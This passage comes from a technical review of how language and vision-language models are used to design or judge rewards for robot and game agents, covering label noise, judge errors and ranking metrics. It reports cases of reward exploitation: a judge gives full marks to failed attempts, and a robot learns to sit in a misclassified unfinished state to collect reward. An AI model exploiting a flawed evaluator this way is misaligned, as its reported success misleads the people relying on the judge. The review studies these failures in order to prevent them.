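| Kitchen: chop vegetables in a given order | 10% | 93% | 1.70 | 4.47 |

The compliance figures cover only agents that completed the task. Agents with two reward functions completed it more often. Thirty people recruited online, 15 for each setting, watched videos without knowing which method had produced them and rated from 1 to 5 how well the agent followed the written preference. In the rescue setting, the two methods got similar ratings for avoiding danger zones, and the difference in ratings came mainly from the order of deliveries (4.76 against 2.42).

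When GPT-4o had to write a single function, it often invented a variable for the last item delivered or guessed the item from the agent's position. Part of the gap would therefore disappear if the simulator recorded the last item. This doesn't explain the kitchen result. A single function could have expressed the chopping order there, but it had to identify each ingredient from its coordinates, and only one candidate got it right. Writing the reward in terms of subtasks such as "chop onion" was much easier.

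The researchers wrote explicit preferences for these tests, and people could see the agents following them. The study didn't test whether a language model would add a preference that nobody stated, such as sparing the cat.

### Programs compared with distilled networks

The clearest advantage of a program is that people can read and edit it. When GPT-4 dropped the penalty for a low torso, the person supervising it noticed and asked it to restore the penalty. Whittingham, by contrast, could only suspect that the distilled network had learned to detect the robot overlapping with the cat. In a program, that rule would be a visible line, and adding a dog would take one more line, whereas the network would need new labels and more training.

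Readers may still not notice what a readable program leaves out. The kettle program is short and clear, but a reader has to think about the task to realise that it leaves out water.

Lee and colleagues also argue that learned reward models take too much compute to run in thousands of parallel simulations. That is true of large models, but the small network that Zheng and colleagues distilled for NetHack slowed training by only about an eighth. Finding a good program can take more compute than using such a network. Eureka may train hundreds of agents on one task, whereas Motif's labels are used to train a single reward model that any number of agents can use.

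The main weakness of a reward program is that it needs named variables. A simulator provides the position of every object, but on real robot arms, Yu and colleagues and Xie and colleagues needed cameras and separate vision models to estimate these positions. Some qualities have no obvious variable even in simulation. Yu and colleagues give the example of asking a robot to "walk gracefully", which is hard to describe in words, let alone in code.

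A learned reward model can work directly from text or images. Motif's network scored NetHack messages without anyone defining a variable for hidden passages or kittens. But a network is limited by its inputs too. Whittingham's network received only a simplified map of the robot, the fruit and the cat, so it could not have penalised the robot for breaking a vase.

None of the experiments with Text2Reward, Eureka or the Reward Design Agent included a reward model distilled from a language model's preferences, so they don't show whether reward code or a distilled model gives better behaviour on the same task. Distilled models and code can also be combined. In MaestroMotif, distilled networks rewarded the individual skills, and a program decided when to use each one.

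The Reward Design Agent turns a vision-language model's judgement of a few runs into changes to the reward code. GPT-5 could require both hands on the package because the simulator records where the hands and the package are. To penalize the humanoid for looking threatening to a bystander, GPT-5 would have had to define "threatening" in terms of positions, speeds and forces.

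## Reward models that judge images and video of robots (2023 to 2026)

A half-folded cloth is hard to score with reward code or with captions like Motif's. A program would have to track many points on the cloth, and different points for each kind of fold. A person can easily see which of two cloths is closer to folded. Researchers turned to vision-language models for this kind of visual judgement.

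### Matching a picture to a sentence

The early methods used CLIP, a pair of neural networks from OpenAI. One turns an image into a vector and the other turns a sentence into a vector. Training on captioned images pushes the two vectors together when the caption belongs to the image, and apart when it doesn't. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used the match as a reward:

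reward = (i · g) / (|i| |g|)

Here i is the vector for the current camera image and g is the vector for a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". Du and colleagues used the same cosine similarity in Crafter, but with a description instead of an image. The method needs no labels and no new reward model.

Much of an image's vector describes things that have nothing to do with the task, such as the floor. To filter these out, Rocamonde and colleagues added a neutral sentence, "a humanoid robot", with vector b. They then moved the image's vector towards the line through b and g:

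reward = 1 − ½ |αp + (1 − α)i − g|²

The vectors i, g and b all have length 1, p is the point on the line nearest to i, and α sets how far i moves toward p. The formula gives the cosine similarity when α is 0, and when α is 1, only the difference between "a humanoid robot" and "a humanoid robot kneeling" counts. Most values in between worked better than either extreme.

In the main test, which used the plain similarity, a simulated humanoid tried to learn eight poses from one sentence each. One of the researchers watched 100 runs per pose and counted a run as a success if the robot held the pose at least half the time. The robot succeeded in every run at kneeling, standing up, raising its arms, doing the splits and sitting in the lotus position. It put its hands on its hips successfully in 64 per cent of runs, and never succeeded at crossing its arms or standing on one leg. Standing with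 crossed arms looks much like ordinary standing, and CLIP probably couldn't tell them apart. Standing on one leg may be impossible for this robot, because its feet are round.

With the simulator's standard colours, the robot knelt in 36 per cent of runs. More realistic colours raised this to 91 per cent, and a better camera position then raised it to 100 per cent. Of four CLIP models, the robot learned to kneel only with the largest, although the models' agreement with human labels had improved steadily with size.

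*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) describes similarity rewards as noisy, inconsistent and heavily dependent on how the user words the task. Training CLIP further on pictures from the task, as the MineDojo project did with videos of Minecraft, helps but is often expensive. According to *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023), another method, RoboCLIP, compares the task description with a video of the whole run and gives a single reward at the end.

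Even if a reward model matched images to sentences more accurately, its reward would still omit any part of the task that the sentence doesn't describe. Rocamonde and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as tasks become harder to describe in one prompt, and they recommend monitoring the trained agents independently.

### Comparing two pictures

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, applied Motif's recipe to images. The user supplies one sentence describing the goal, and the system repeats four steps:

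1. The agent acts, and the system stores a picture of each situation.
2. The system draws two stored pictures at random, and a vision-language model describes how well each achieves the goal.
3. A second prompt, which includes this analysis, asks for a label: 0 if the first picture is better, 1 if the second is, and −1 if there is no clear difference.
4. A reward model trains on the labels using the Bradley-Terry formula. The system then recalculates the reward for every stored step, and the agent continues training.

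Motif's labels came from old recordings, while RL-VLM-F keeps collecting labels as the agent's behavior changes. RL-VLM-F also discards pairs labeled −1, whereas Motif used them to bring the two rewards closer together.

The tests covered seven simulated tasks, including opening a drawer, straightening a rope and folding a cloth. Google's Gemini Pro supplied the labels for six of them, but it did badly on cloth folding, so OpenAI's GPT-4V labeled that task. Rewards based on CLIP solved only the easiest task, balancing a pole on a cart. RL-VLM-F did better than the CLIP-based rewards on every task. It also did better than a version in which the same vision-language model scored single pictures from 0 to 1.

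Scoring failed on the drawer task. The vision-language model probably gave 0 to most of the pictures, and the reward model learned to output 0 for everything, so the agent had nothing to learn from. A comparison can still identify the better of two poor attempts.

Wang and colleagues also trained agents on labels from each task's hand-written reward, which should have been an upper limit on performance. RL-VLM-F matched or beat these agents on every task except folding the cloth. It beat them at sweeping a cube into a hole, and Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the hand-written reward included a bonus for grasping the cube, which the robot doesn't need to do. The sentence given to the vision-language model mentioned only the distance between the cube and the hole.

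The labels were more reliable when the two pictures differed more, but because the pictures are stills, even a perfect label can reflect only where the cube is, not how it got there. In three of the tasks, Wang and colleagues also made the robot invisible so that the vision-language model would focus on the object. A reward model trained on such pictures can't penalise anything the arm does unless it affects where the objects are.

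Other researchers have since dropped the reward model and trained the policy directly on the vision-language model's preferences (*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling*).

### Scoring videos of real robots

In *RoboReward* (January 2026), Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues moved from still pictures in a simulator to videos of real robots. They trained vision-language models to score a video of a whole attempt from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means nothing relevant to the instruction has changed, 4 means the robot missed one minor requirement, and 5 means the final state meets every requirement. They chose this scale after a simulated test in which robots learned faster when a trained reward model gave them a progress score than when it gave them a yes-or-no reward.

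The hard part was finding failures to learn from. Most of the videos came from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations by 22 kinds of robot, and these were all successes. Lee and colleagues manufactured failures from them in two ways:

- They kept the video and changed the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a partial success if the instruction was to put the pepper on the shelf, and a failure if it was to clean the pot.
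- They kept the instruction and cut the video short, so that the robot doesn't finish.

GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, analysed the videos, planned the false instructions and checked the scores. Lee and colleagues added videos from RoboArena, a project in which people score robots' real attempts, including failed ones, which brought the training set to 45,072 scored episodes. Generating the labels took several rounds of analysis and checking, which would be too slow to repeat while a robot trains, so they distilled the labels into two versions of Qwen3-VL, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

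For the benchmark, a person checked each of another 2,831 episodes. A model's error is the average distance between its scores and the correct ones. For example, a model that scores two episodes 5 and 2, when the correct scores are 4 and 2, has an error of 0.5.

| Model | Error, average over all datasets | Error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
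| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B without the extra training | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

GPT-5 mini's second place may overstate its ability. The manufactured failures had to pass a check by GPT-5 mini before a person saw them, so most of the cases where it would have disagreed with the label had already been removed. In RoboArena, where people gave the scores, both RoboReward models did better than GPT-5 mini. The general-purpose models in the table all date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

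Lee and colleagues then used the scores to train a real robot arm on two tasks. For comparison, they also trained it using a person's judgment of success or failure, and using scores from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model built for reasoning about robots.

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
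| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, so the gap between RoboReward and the person on the monkey task is five attempts. The gap between RoboReward and Gemini is harder to attribute to chance.

### Full marks for a closed drawer

Some of Gemini's mistakes would be obvious to anyone watching. It gave 5 out of 5 to a video in which the gripper fails to grasp the handle and falls to one side, and the drawer stays closed. It gave 2 to a video in which the robot opens the drawer, and 5 to one that ends with the toy monkey hanging in the air above the towel.

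Lee and colleagues asked Gemini to describe the same videos. It identified the objects correctly, including the label on a can of green beans. But for the video of the closed drawer, it described fingers closing around the handle and the arm pulling back. Lee and colleagues suggest that it inferred a typical sequence of events from partial evidence.

If so, common sense was part of the problem. Knowing what usually happens after a gripper reaches for a handle helps with planning, but a reward model that relies on this knowledge will approve attempts that only begin in the usual way, and a robot in training makes many such attempts.

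### The nut that never reached the peg

A mistaken 5 does more damage in training than in a benchmark, because the agent can learn to get it. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* with a simulated robot that had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. At every step, Qwen3-VL 8B received frames from the attempt so far and answered whether the robot had completed the task, and the robot earned a reward of 1 for each yes.

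The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task in any of five repetitions. Chat models trained against a flawed reward model often improve before they get worse, but this agent didn't improve at all.

Such a complete failure is hard to predict from the error rates on demonstrations. In clips from successful demonstrations, Qwen3-VL wrongly classified the nut as on the peg in a seemingly tolerable 5.3 per cent of the clips where it was not yet there. But it recognised the nut as on the peg in only 0.6 per cent of the clips where it was. An agent could therefore get more reward by staying in a misclassified unfinished state than by finishing the task. Once it finds such a state, it can return there in every run.

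### Rewriting the question

Gumbsch and colleagues kept the vision-language model as it was and changed its instruction. Their method, Demo2Reward, needs a few demonstrations in which someone has marked when the task is complete. It cuts each demonstration into clips that all start at the beginning and end one step later each time, so three demonstrations provide hundreds of test questions. A second vision-language model receives the current instruction, its error rates and some of the clips it got wrong, and proposes a new instruction. The system keeps the new one if it raises

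score = TNR + 0.01 × TPR

The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of unfinished clips that get a "no", and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of finished clips that get a "yes". The search runs for 100 rounds before the robot starts training.

The weight is only 0.01 because failing to reward a success slows the robot's learning, which is less harmful than rewarding a failure and teaching it to fail. In a task of putting a can into a container, the reward model using the original instruction classified every finished clip as a success, but also 26.1 per cent of unfinished ones, for a score of 0.749. With the best new instruction, it accepted 68.8 per cent of finished clips and no unfinished ones, for a score of 1.007.

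An instruction that always produces the answer "no" would score exactly 1, which is almost as high. The search sometimes got stuck on such a useless instruction, so Gumbsch and colleagues repeated the search ten times for each task and kept the best result.

For the nut, the new instruction removed the false positives on the demonstrations, but the model recognised only 14.9 per cent of finished clips. In the policy experiments, where the robot received one verdict at the end of each run, the new instructions still raised success rates by up to 40 per cent on the simulated tasks. On a real arm that had to put a lid on a pot, the success rate after about 100 runs was 20 per cent higher than with the original instruction and about the same as with a reward based on the gripper's measured position.

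Some of the new instructions are strange. One refers to a red stick, although the stick is blue. Two of the three instructions for closing a box require the robot to have lifted the box off the table, which was not part of the task. These instructions work because they fit what the vision-language model detects in those demonstrations. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the instructions may stop working if the visual conditions change.

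They also tried RoboReward as the judge on simulated tasks, and the robots didn't learn to do them reliably. RoboReward was trained on videos of real robots, and that training may not carry over to simulated images. Rocamonde and colleagues had to change how their simulator looked for a similar reason.

### Asking for more confidence

A simpler remedy is to require more than a yes from the reward model. In *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a robot policy learns partly from generated video. One model predicts what the cameras would show if the robot took certain actions, and a version of Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters picks out the runs it judges successful. The policy learns to imitate those runs, including any failures that Qwen3-VL mistakes for successes.

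Guo and colleagues labelled 40 runs by hand and compared them with the model's plain yes-or-no answers.

| | Model answered yes | Model answered no |
|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeded | 15 | 7 |
| Robot failed | 8 | 10 |

Of the 23 runs the model answered "yes" for, 8 were failures, so about a third of the examples would have taught the wrong thing. Guo and colleagues then accepted a run only if the model gave the word "yes" a probability above 0.8. The number of false positives fell substantially.

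A higher threshold can also reject real successes. That matters little here, because the system can generate more video. After two rounds of training, the robot succeeded in 86.8 per cent of attempts at five kinds of task, up from 46.0 per cent. Without the generated runs, it reached 75.2 per cent. Guo and colleagues didn't train a policy without the threshold, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from it. A threshold doesn't filter out mistakes that the model makes with high confidence.

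*LAGEA* (Chowdhury, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) instead limits how much the vision-language model's feedback can affect the reward. The simulator still decides whether the robot has succeeded. After each run, a small vision-language model describes what went wrong, and the system turns this feedback into extra rewards for moving towards the goal and in the direction the feedback suggests. These rewards apply only while the task is unfinished, and they shrink as the robot improves. Average success on a standard set of robot tasks with random goals was 9.0 per cent higher than with the best earlier methods.

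The extra reward resembles potential-based shaping but lacks its guarantee. The system computes the change in a potential and passes it through tanh to keep it between −1 and 1. Suppose three steps forward each raise the scaled potential by 0.5 and one large step back undoes them, with γ at 1 for simplicity. The forward steps earn 0.46 each, or 1.39 in total, while the step back loses only 0.91. In principle, a robot could collect extra reward by repeatedly creeping forward and jumping back, as the bicycle did by riding in circles. The small and shrinking weight on this reward limits how much the robot could gain.

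### Success that people would reject

A robot can also complete its task in an unacceptable way. RoboReward's scale rates only the final state, so a robot told to bring the fruit to the sofa can still earn a 5 if it steps on the cat along the way. Demo2Reward's instructions also focus on the last frame. Whittingham's prompt was broader and covered whether the robot's actions aligned with human values.

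Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, tested whether reward models that score every frame do any better. They used three:

- ReWind learns from successful demonstrations and altered copies of them. In a successful video its target is the fraction of the video that has passed, so 0.6 at frame 60 of 100. In an altered copy the target is 0.
- GVL asks a general-purpose model, here GPT-5, to judge how far the task has progressed.
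- Dopamine is a vision-language model with further training on progress labels.

The test videos came from RoboArena, where a person had scored each attempt from 0 to 100. For each task, Tian and colleagues took every pair of attempts with different human scores and checked whether the reward model's totals put them in the same order:

accuracy = 1 − (pairs in the wrong order) / (all pairs)

If a person scores three attempts 90, 50 and 10, and the reward model swaps the top two, it orders one of the three pairs wrongly, so its accuracy is 0.67, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

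The three models' accuracy was between 0.72 and 0.77 on picking things up and putting them down. It fell to the low or middle 0.6s on pouring and on turning objects to a new position. It was between 0.52 and 0.62 on using tools, such as wiping a whiteboard, and the lowest of these scores were hardly better than guessing.

In one of Tian and colleagues' videos, a robot was told to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting the bowl. The robot lifted the lid and moved it to the table but knocked into the bowl, and all three models gave high rewards even though the instruction had ruled this out. In another video, a robot poured nuts onto a plate and spilled some over the edge, while the rewards from GVL and ReWind kept rising.

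ReWind's training target explains this. The model is trained on successful demonstrations to give more reward the further along the task looks, and none of those demonstrations contains a spill.

### The case for recording failures

Tian and colleagues blame the training data, which contains few robot failures. Text with insults or bad logic is plentiful and costs almost nothing to produce, but producing robot failures takes time and can damage the robot or its surroundings. Developers who train robots by imitation also filter out failures so the robot won't copy them.

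Tian and colleagues accept that vision-language models have already seen plenty of accidents on the internet, but argue that this material rarely shows a robot completing a task unsafely or carelessly, along with a person's judgement of how bad that was. They also argue against blaming the cameras, which don't record force or touch, because people can judge these attempts well without those signals.

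To test their explanation, Tian and colleagues added examples of failure to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions of typical failures made little difference. Adding videos of the failures improved accuracy by about 8 per cent on simple tasks, where the mistakes are easy to see. For pouring and using tools, accuracy improved by about 10 per cent, but only when the prompt also included an example of how the reward should drop during a bad attempt. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the result doesn't show that examples of failure on one task help a model judge another.

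The RoboReward experiments provide some indirect evidence about whether manufactured failures could replace real ones. When Lee and colleagues left out all the manufactured failures, the 4-billion-parameter model's average error rose from 0.845 to 1.450. But on RoboArena, where the failures are real, it barely changed, from 0.806 to 0.797. These relabelled and shortened videos helped the model recognise a wrong or unfinished task. They contain no spills or collisions that weren't in the original demonstrations, so a model can learn little from them about tasks completed carelessly.

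Tian and colleagues mainly want companies and laboratories to stop throwing away recordings of failures that happen during testing and everyday use, and to release them in a common format. They also want better simulated failures to supplement the real ones. They consider causing accidents on purpose an option under controlled conditions, but they don't ask anyone to do it.

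## How accurate distilled rewards are (2024 to 2026)

More recordings of robot failures would give reward models the right situations to learn from, but the labels could still be wrong. Every language model tested as a labeller has mislabelled something, and a reward model learns wrong labels as readily as right ones. The harm depends on which labels are wrong as well as how many. Researchers can also check the finished reward directly by using a task whose true reward they already know.

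### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a labeller compares a robot's detour around the cat with the straight path over it. If its errors are random, it picks the wrong path with the same probability for every such pair. At an error rate of 30 per cent, the labels have the same average effect as a graded label of 0.7, which leaves a reward gap of about 0.85 in favour of the detour. At 45 per cent the gap shrinks to 0.20. Random errors therefore weaken the reward but don't reverse it unless the error rate exceeds one half.

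The more often labels are wrong, the more of them a designer needs. For the majority to be right 95 per cent of the time, a designer needs about 15 labels when 30 per cent are wrong and about 270 when 45 per cent are wrong.

Systematic errors depend on the pair's contents. GPT-4o-mini, for example, often mistook the bloodstain for a spill. If a labeller makes that mistake in 80 per cent of the pairs that contain a bloodstain, collecting more labels only reinforces the reward model's tendency to score bloodstains as good.

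A theorem in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* locates the border between harmless and harmful errors. It applies to a different loss from the usual cross-entropy:

loss = 1 − average of y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards of the two runs in a pair, y is 1 if the label favours the first run and −1 if it favours the second, and α sets how steeply the loss reacts to a difference. For any pair, the loss under one label and the loss under the opposite label add up to 2. So if the loss with the correct label is L, and the labeller is wrong with probability η, the expected loss is

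(1 − η)L + η(2 − L) = 2η + (1 − 2η)L

As long as η is below one half, the factor 1 − 2η is positive, so lowering L lowers the expected loss. A reward that orders every pair correctly is therefore still the best, even if errors are far more common on some pairs than on others. The proof assumes that such a reward exists and that α is very large. Where η exceeds one half, the factor is negative and training favours the wrong order.

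Cross-entropy has no such guarantee, because a single wrong label can increase the loss without limit. If the reward model scores the correct run 50 points higher and the label is wrong, the cross-entropy loss is about 50, while the new loss never exceeds 2. On three simulated control tasks, reward models trained with the new loss did at least as well as those trained with cross-entropy.

### Turning doubt into a zero reward

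Changing the loss is one way to cope with errors. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, kept cross-entropy and changed how the agent receives its reward. Their method has four steps:

1. Sample pairs of consecutive situations from the environment.
2. Ask a language model which situation in each pair is closer to the goal, if necessary several times.
3. Train a network on the answers to give each situation s a score σ(s).
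4. Reward the agent for the change in score, σ(new situation) − σ(old situation).

To see what happens when the language model is unsure, suppose it prefers situation a to situation b in a share c of its answers. Write d for σ(a) − σ(b), and p for the predicted probability that a is better. Averaged over the answers, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to d is p − c, so the loss is smallest when p equals c. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this means

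d = log(c / (1 − c))

If the model prefers *a* to *b* nine times out of ten, moving from *b* to *a* earns a reward of about 2.2. The reward falls to 0.4 if the model prefers *a* six times out of ten, and to zero if its answers split evenly. The agent therefore gets little reward or penalty for steps the model can't judge.

Using the score itself as the reward doesn't have this effect. Two situations that the labeller can't tell apart also get equal scores, but if both scores are 3, the agent receives a reward of 3 at every step for staying where it is.

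The new reward has the form of potential-based shaping with γ set to 1, so an agent can't gain reward by going in circles. But it isn't added to a task reward, and the agent loses nothing by taking longer, so Lin and colleagues had to subtract a small penalty at each step in most of their tests. The size of the penalty mattered much less than when they used the score directly.

They tested the method on three simulated control tasks and three small grid worlds, where an agent must reach a target past zero, one or two locked doors. In the grid worlds they knew the correct order of every pair, so they could measure the accuracy of both the language model's labels and the score network trained on them. Each table cell gives the accuracy of the labels first, then that of the network.

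| World | Llama 3 8B | Mixtral | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No locked door | 69%, 77% | 76%, 89% | 93%, 98% | 100%, 100% |
| One locked door | 54%, 55% | 65%, 74% | 89%, 97% | 98%, 98% |
| Two locked doors | 58%, 66% | 60%, 66% | 90%, 96% | 99%, 99% |

The network was always at least as accurate as its labels, and usually more accurate. It has to give similar situations similar scores, so correct labels on neighbouring situations presumably outweigh an isolated wrong one. Distillation can therefore remove some of a labeller's errors, provided they are scattered.

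With one query per pair and labels from GPT-4 or Llama 3 70B, agents in the grid worlds learned fastest from the change in score. With labels from Mixtral or Llama 3 8B, no method worked in grid worlds with a locked door. On one control task, a hopping robot, the weaker labellers did better with the score as a direct reward. The prompt asked them to compare the robot's speeds, and Lin and colleagues think the labels encouraged the robot to go ever faster when it only had to keep moving forward.

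Querying a poor labeller repeatedly can make up for its errors if they are random. Lin and colleagues randomly flipped correct rankings for the world with two locked doors until only 60 per cent were right. The agents got no return with one simulated query per pair, but came close to the best possible return with ten. When each answer is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority of ten independent answers is correct for 63 per cent of pairs and wrong for only 17 per cent. The other 20 per cent are ties, which yield no reward.

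A real language model's answers to the same question are not independent, since whatever misled it the first time is still in the prompt. Even so, Lin and colleagues found that querying Mixtral five times instead of once led to faster learning and higher returns on all four tasks they tried, with the largest gain in the environment with one locked door. Some of Mixtral's errors must therefore have varied between queries. The tests were simple, and GPT-4 made almost no errors to correct. The method also assumes that the designer can sample pairs from anywhere in the environment, which is rarely possible outside a simulator.

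Lin (2025), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models*, extended the method to teams, where a shared reward doesn't reveal which agent earned it. For each agent, the language model ranks each pair of situations from that agent's point of view. Repeated queries helped here too. In a task with two switches, when labels were 70 per cent accurate, agents failed with one label per pair but learned some useful behaviour with four.

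In a rescue task, a team of agents learned slightly faster from GPT-4o's labels than from labels produced by a hand-written rule. The rule always sent one agent to clear the rubble blocking a passage first, even when that agent was next to other rubble and would have to come back for it.

### Wrong on almost half the pairs

An overall error rate can mislead when the errors are systematic. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) used three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model, to compare pictures of a pole balancing on a cart. They trained some agents on the models' labels and others on labels with the same share of errors, placed at random. Returns closer to zero are better.

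| Labeller | Wrong labels | Return with the labeller's own errors | Return with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| 32 billion | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| 72 billion | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |

The smallest model's labels were barely more accurate than a coin toss, yet an agent trained on them learned to balance the pole. An agent trained on labels with random errors at the same rate could not balance it at all. Most of the small model's mistakes were on pictures that looked nearly alike. Confusing a one-degree lean with a two-degree lean does little harm as long as the labeller recognises that 40 degrees is worse. Random errors affect comparisons with the 40-degree lean just as often as comparisons between the two small ones.

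If nine tenths of the pairs were almost identical, a labeller that guessed on those and was always right on the rest would get 45 per cent of the labels wrong but still give the agent all the information it needs.

In the other two rows, by contrast, agents did better at low error rates with random errors than with the vision-language model's own. Li and colleagues ran the larger models only once each, so these differences may be due to chance, but they count against the idea that a model's errors are always less harmful than random ones.

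On a harder task, in which a robot arm pushes a football into a goal, the three models got 46, 36 and 30 per cent of the labels wrong, and none of the agents learned the task. The mistakes again tended to involve similar pictures, but the ball's position was also hard to judge, because doing so requires a sense of depth and the goal sometimes almost hid the ball. Agents trained on labels with random errors at the same rates also failed to learn the task.

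### Errors that remain dangerous

Li and colleagues also introduced labelling errors deliberately to test which kinds do the most damage. A program used the true reward of a simulated walking or running robot to label pairs of runs correctly, then flipped a chosen share of the labels. The agents used RIME, a method designed to filter out wrong labels by treating as suspect those that contradict what the reward model already predicts. The table gives average returns over five runs with 30 per cent of the labels wrong.

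| Which labels were wrong | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Those on similar runs | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Those the reward model was least sure about | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| A mix of the last two criteria | 369 | 295 | 156 |

The results vary a lot between runs and between robots. All of the targeted errors were worse than random ones for two of the three robots, but none were for the walker. With 40 per cent of labels wrong, the cheetah reached 309 when the errors were random but only 2 when they fell where the reward model's confidence was lowest.

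The reward model may rate a pair as equal even when the two behaviours look different. Early in training, it may not have learned the difference yet, and a correct label would teach it. A filter like RIME can't catch a wrong label on such a pair, because the reward model predicts no preference for the label to contradict. In these tests, the program flipped every label in the uncertain region, so the error rate there was 100 per cent, far above the theorem's limit of 50 per cent for any pair, even though the overall rate was 30 per cent. In most comparisons, methods without any filter for wrong labels matched or beat RIME.

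The dangerous errors are those a labeller makes consistently about an important kind of situation. Asking again doesn't reveal them, because a labeller that is consistently wrong can't be distinguished this way from one that is consistently right. Lin and colleagues' method would give its largest rewards to such errors. Their proof shows that inconsistent answers lead to a reward of zero, so it protects against wrong answers only to the extent that those answers are inconsistent.

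A designer can sometimes make a consistent error cancel out. For example, asking GPT-4 Turbo to compare maze runs in both orders cancelled out its bias toward the second run. This works if the designer knows what the error depends on and can reverse it. The bloodstain question has nothing to reverse, so the method can't correct the error there.

Even rare errors can be enough, as they were for the robot that never put the nut on the peg.

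### Comparing two rankings

Where researchers do know the true reward, they can measure how far a learned one departs from it. They can't just subtract one from the other, because doubling every reward changes all the numbers and none of the behaviour. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, compare rankings instead. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, or TAC, takes pairs of runs that a person has ranked and checks how the reward function orders them:

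TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the reward function and the person rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

They illustrate rankings with a self-driving car. A safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A risky car that drives safely nine times out of ten and otherwise crashes has an average return of 4. The reward function therefore ranks the options, from best to worst, as safe, risky, parked and crashed. Most people would prefer the parked car to the risky one. Their ranking agrees with the reward function's on five of the six pairs and disagrees on one, so TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

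If the designer raises the crash penalty to 90, the risky car's return becomes 0, tying it with the parked car. P is then 5, Q is 0 and X is 1, so TAC rises to 5/√30, or about 0.91. With a penalty of 100, the risky car's return is −1, the two rankings match, and TAC is 1.

When there are no ties, TAC equals twice the share of correctly ordered pairs, minus 1. A value of 0.5 means the reward function orders three in four pairs correctly, and 0 means it does no better than guessing. Potential-based shaping doesn't change TAC if all runs start the same way. The loss in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* is a smooth version of TAC that a network can train on.

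TAC has two weaknesses. It counts every misordered pair equally, whether the reward scores two good drives in the wrong order or scores a crash above a safe drive. It also depends on which runs are in the sample and how many there are. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tested whether TAC could predict which rewards for a racing game would lead to agents that the same judge preferred. Its predictions were reliable only with a large enough set of preferences, and the project's design process had collected only ten per round for at most four rounds.

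### A reward learned from imagined runs

In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (September 2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill used TAC to test a reward distilled without any recorded behaviour. Most methods need runs to compare, so someone has to produce them, including bad ones. This is a serious obstacle when the runs are lockdowns or insulin treatments. Their method, EARS, has a language model compare hypothetical runs instead.

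In its first stage, two copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro hold a structured conversation. One plays a facilitator and the other plays a stakeholder, somebody affected by the agent's decisions. They list the objectives people might have, discard those that the available data can't measure, and write a short Python function to measure each of the rest. For a pandemic, the features measured might be the share of people who are critically ill, the strictness of the rules and the strain on hospitals. The models also estimate the range each feature's total could take over a whole run.

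An imagined run is simply a list of such totals, drawn at random from those ranges. In the second stage, a labeller compares pairs of imagined runs that differ in at most two features, and the method learns a weight for each feature:

reward = w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + …

Suppose the penalty is a for each unit of illness and b for each unit of strictness. The labeller rejects one more unit of illness in exchange for 10 fewer units of strictness, so a must be greater than 10b. It then accepts one more unit of illness in exchange for 20 fewer units of strictness, so a must be less than 20b. The answers for 5 and 30 units follow from these bounds, so asking about them would add nothing, while asking about 15 would halve the remaining range. EARS applies this principle by generating many candidate pairs and asking about the pair whose ranking varies most across the weights that are still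 plausible.

### Describing a goal or comparing outcomes

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS in the pandemic, insulin and traffic simulations that Pan and colleagues had used, with two different true rewards for each. They compared it with having Gemini 3 write the whole reward program. Unlike Eureka, Gemini 3 did not test and revise its program. Both methods received the same description of the goal. To make it as precise as possible, the researchers showed a language model the true reward's code and asked it to describe the reward in words, including the exact trade-offs. They then computed TAC on 500 real runs.

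| True reward | TAC, Gemini 3 writes the reward | TAC, Gemini 3 compares imagined runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic 1: illness, strictness, changes of rules, and tightening them when few people are infected | −0.14 | 0.32 |
| Pandemic 2: the same without the last item | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin 1: health risk and amount of insulin | 0.21 | 0.84 |
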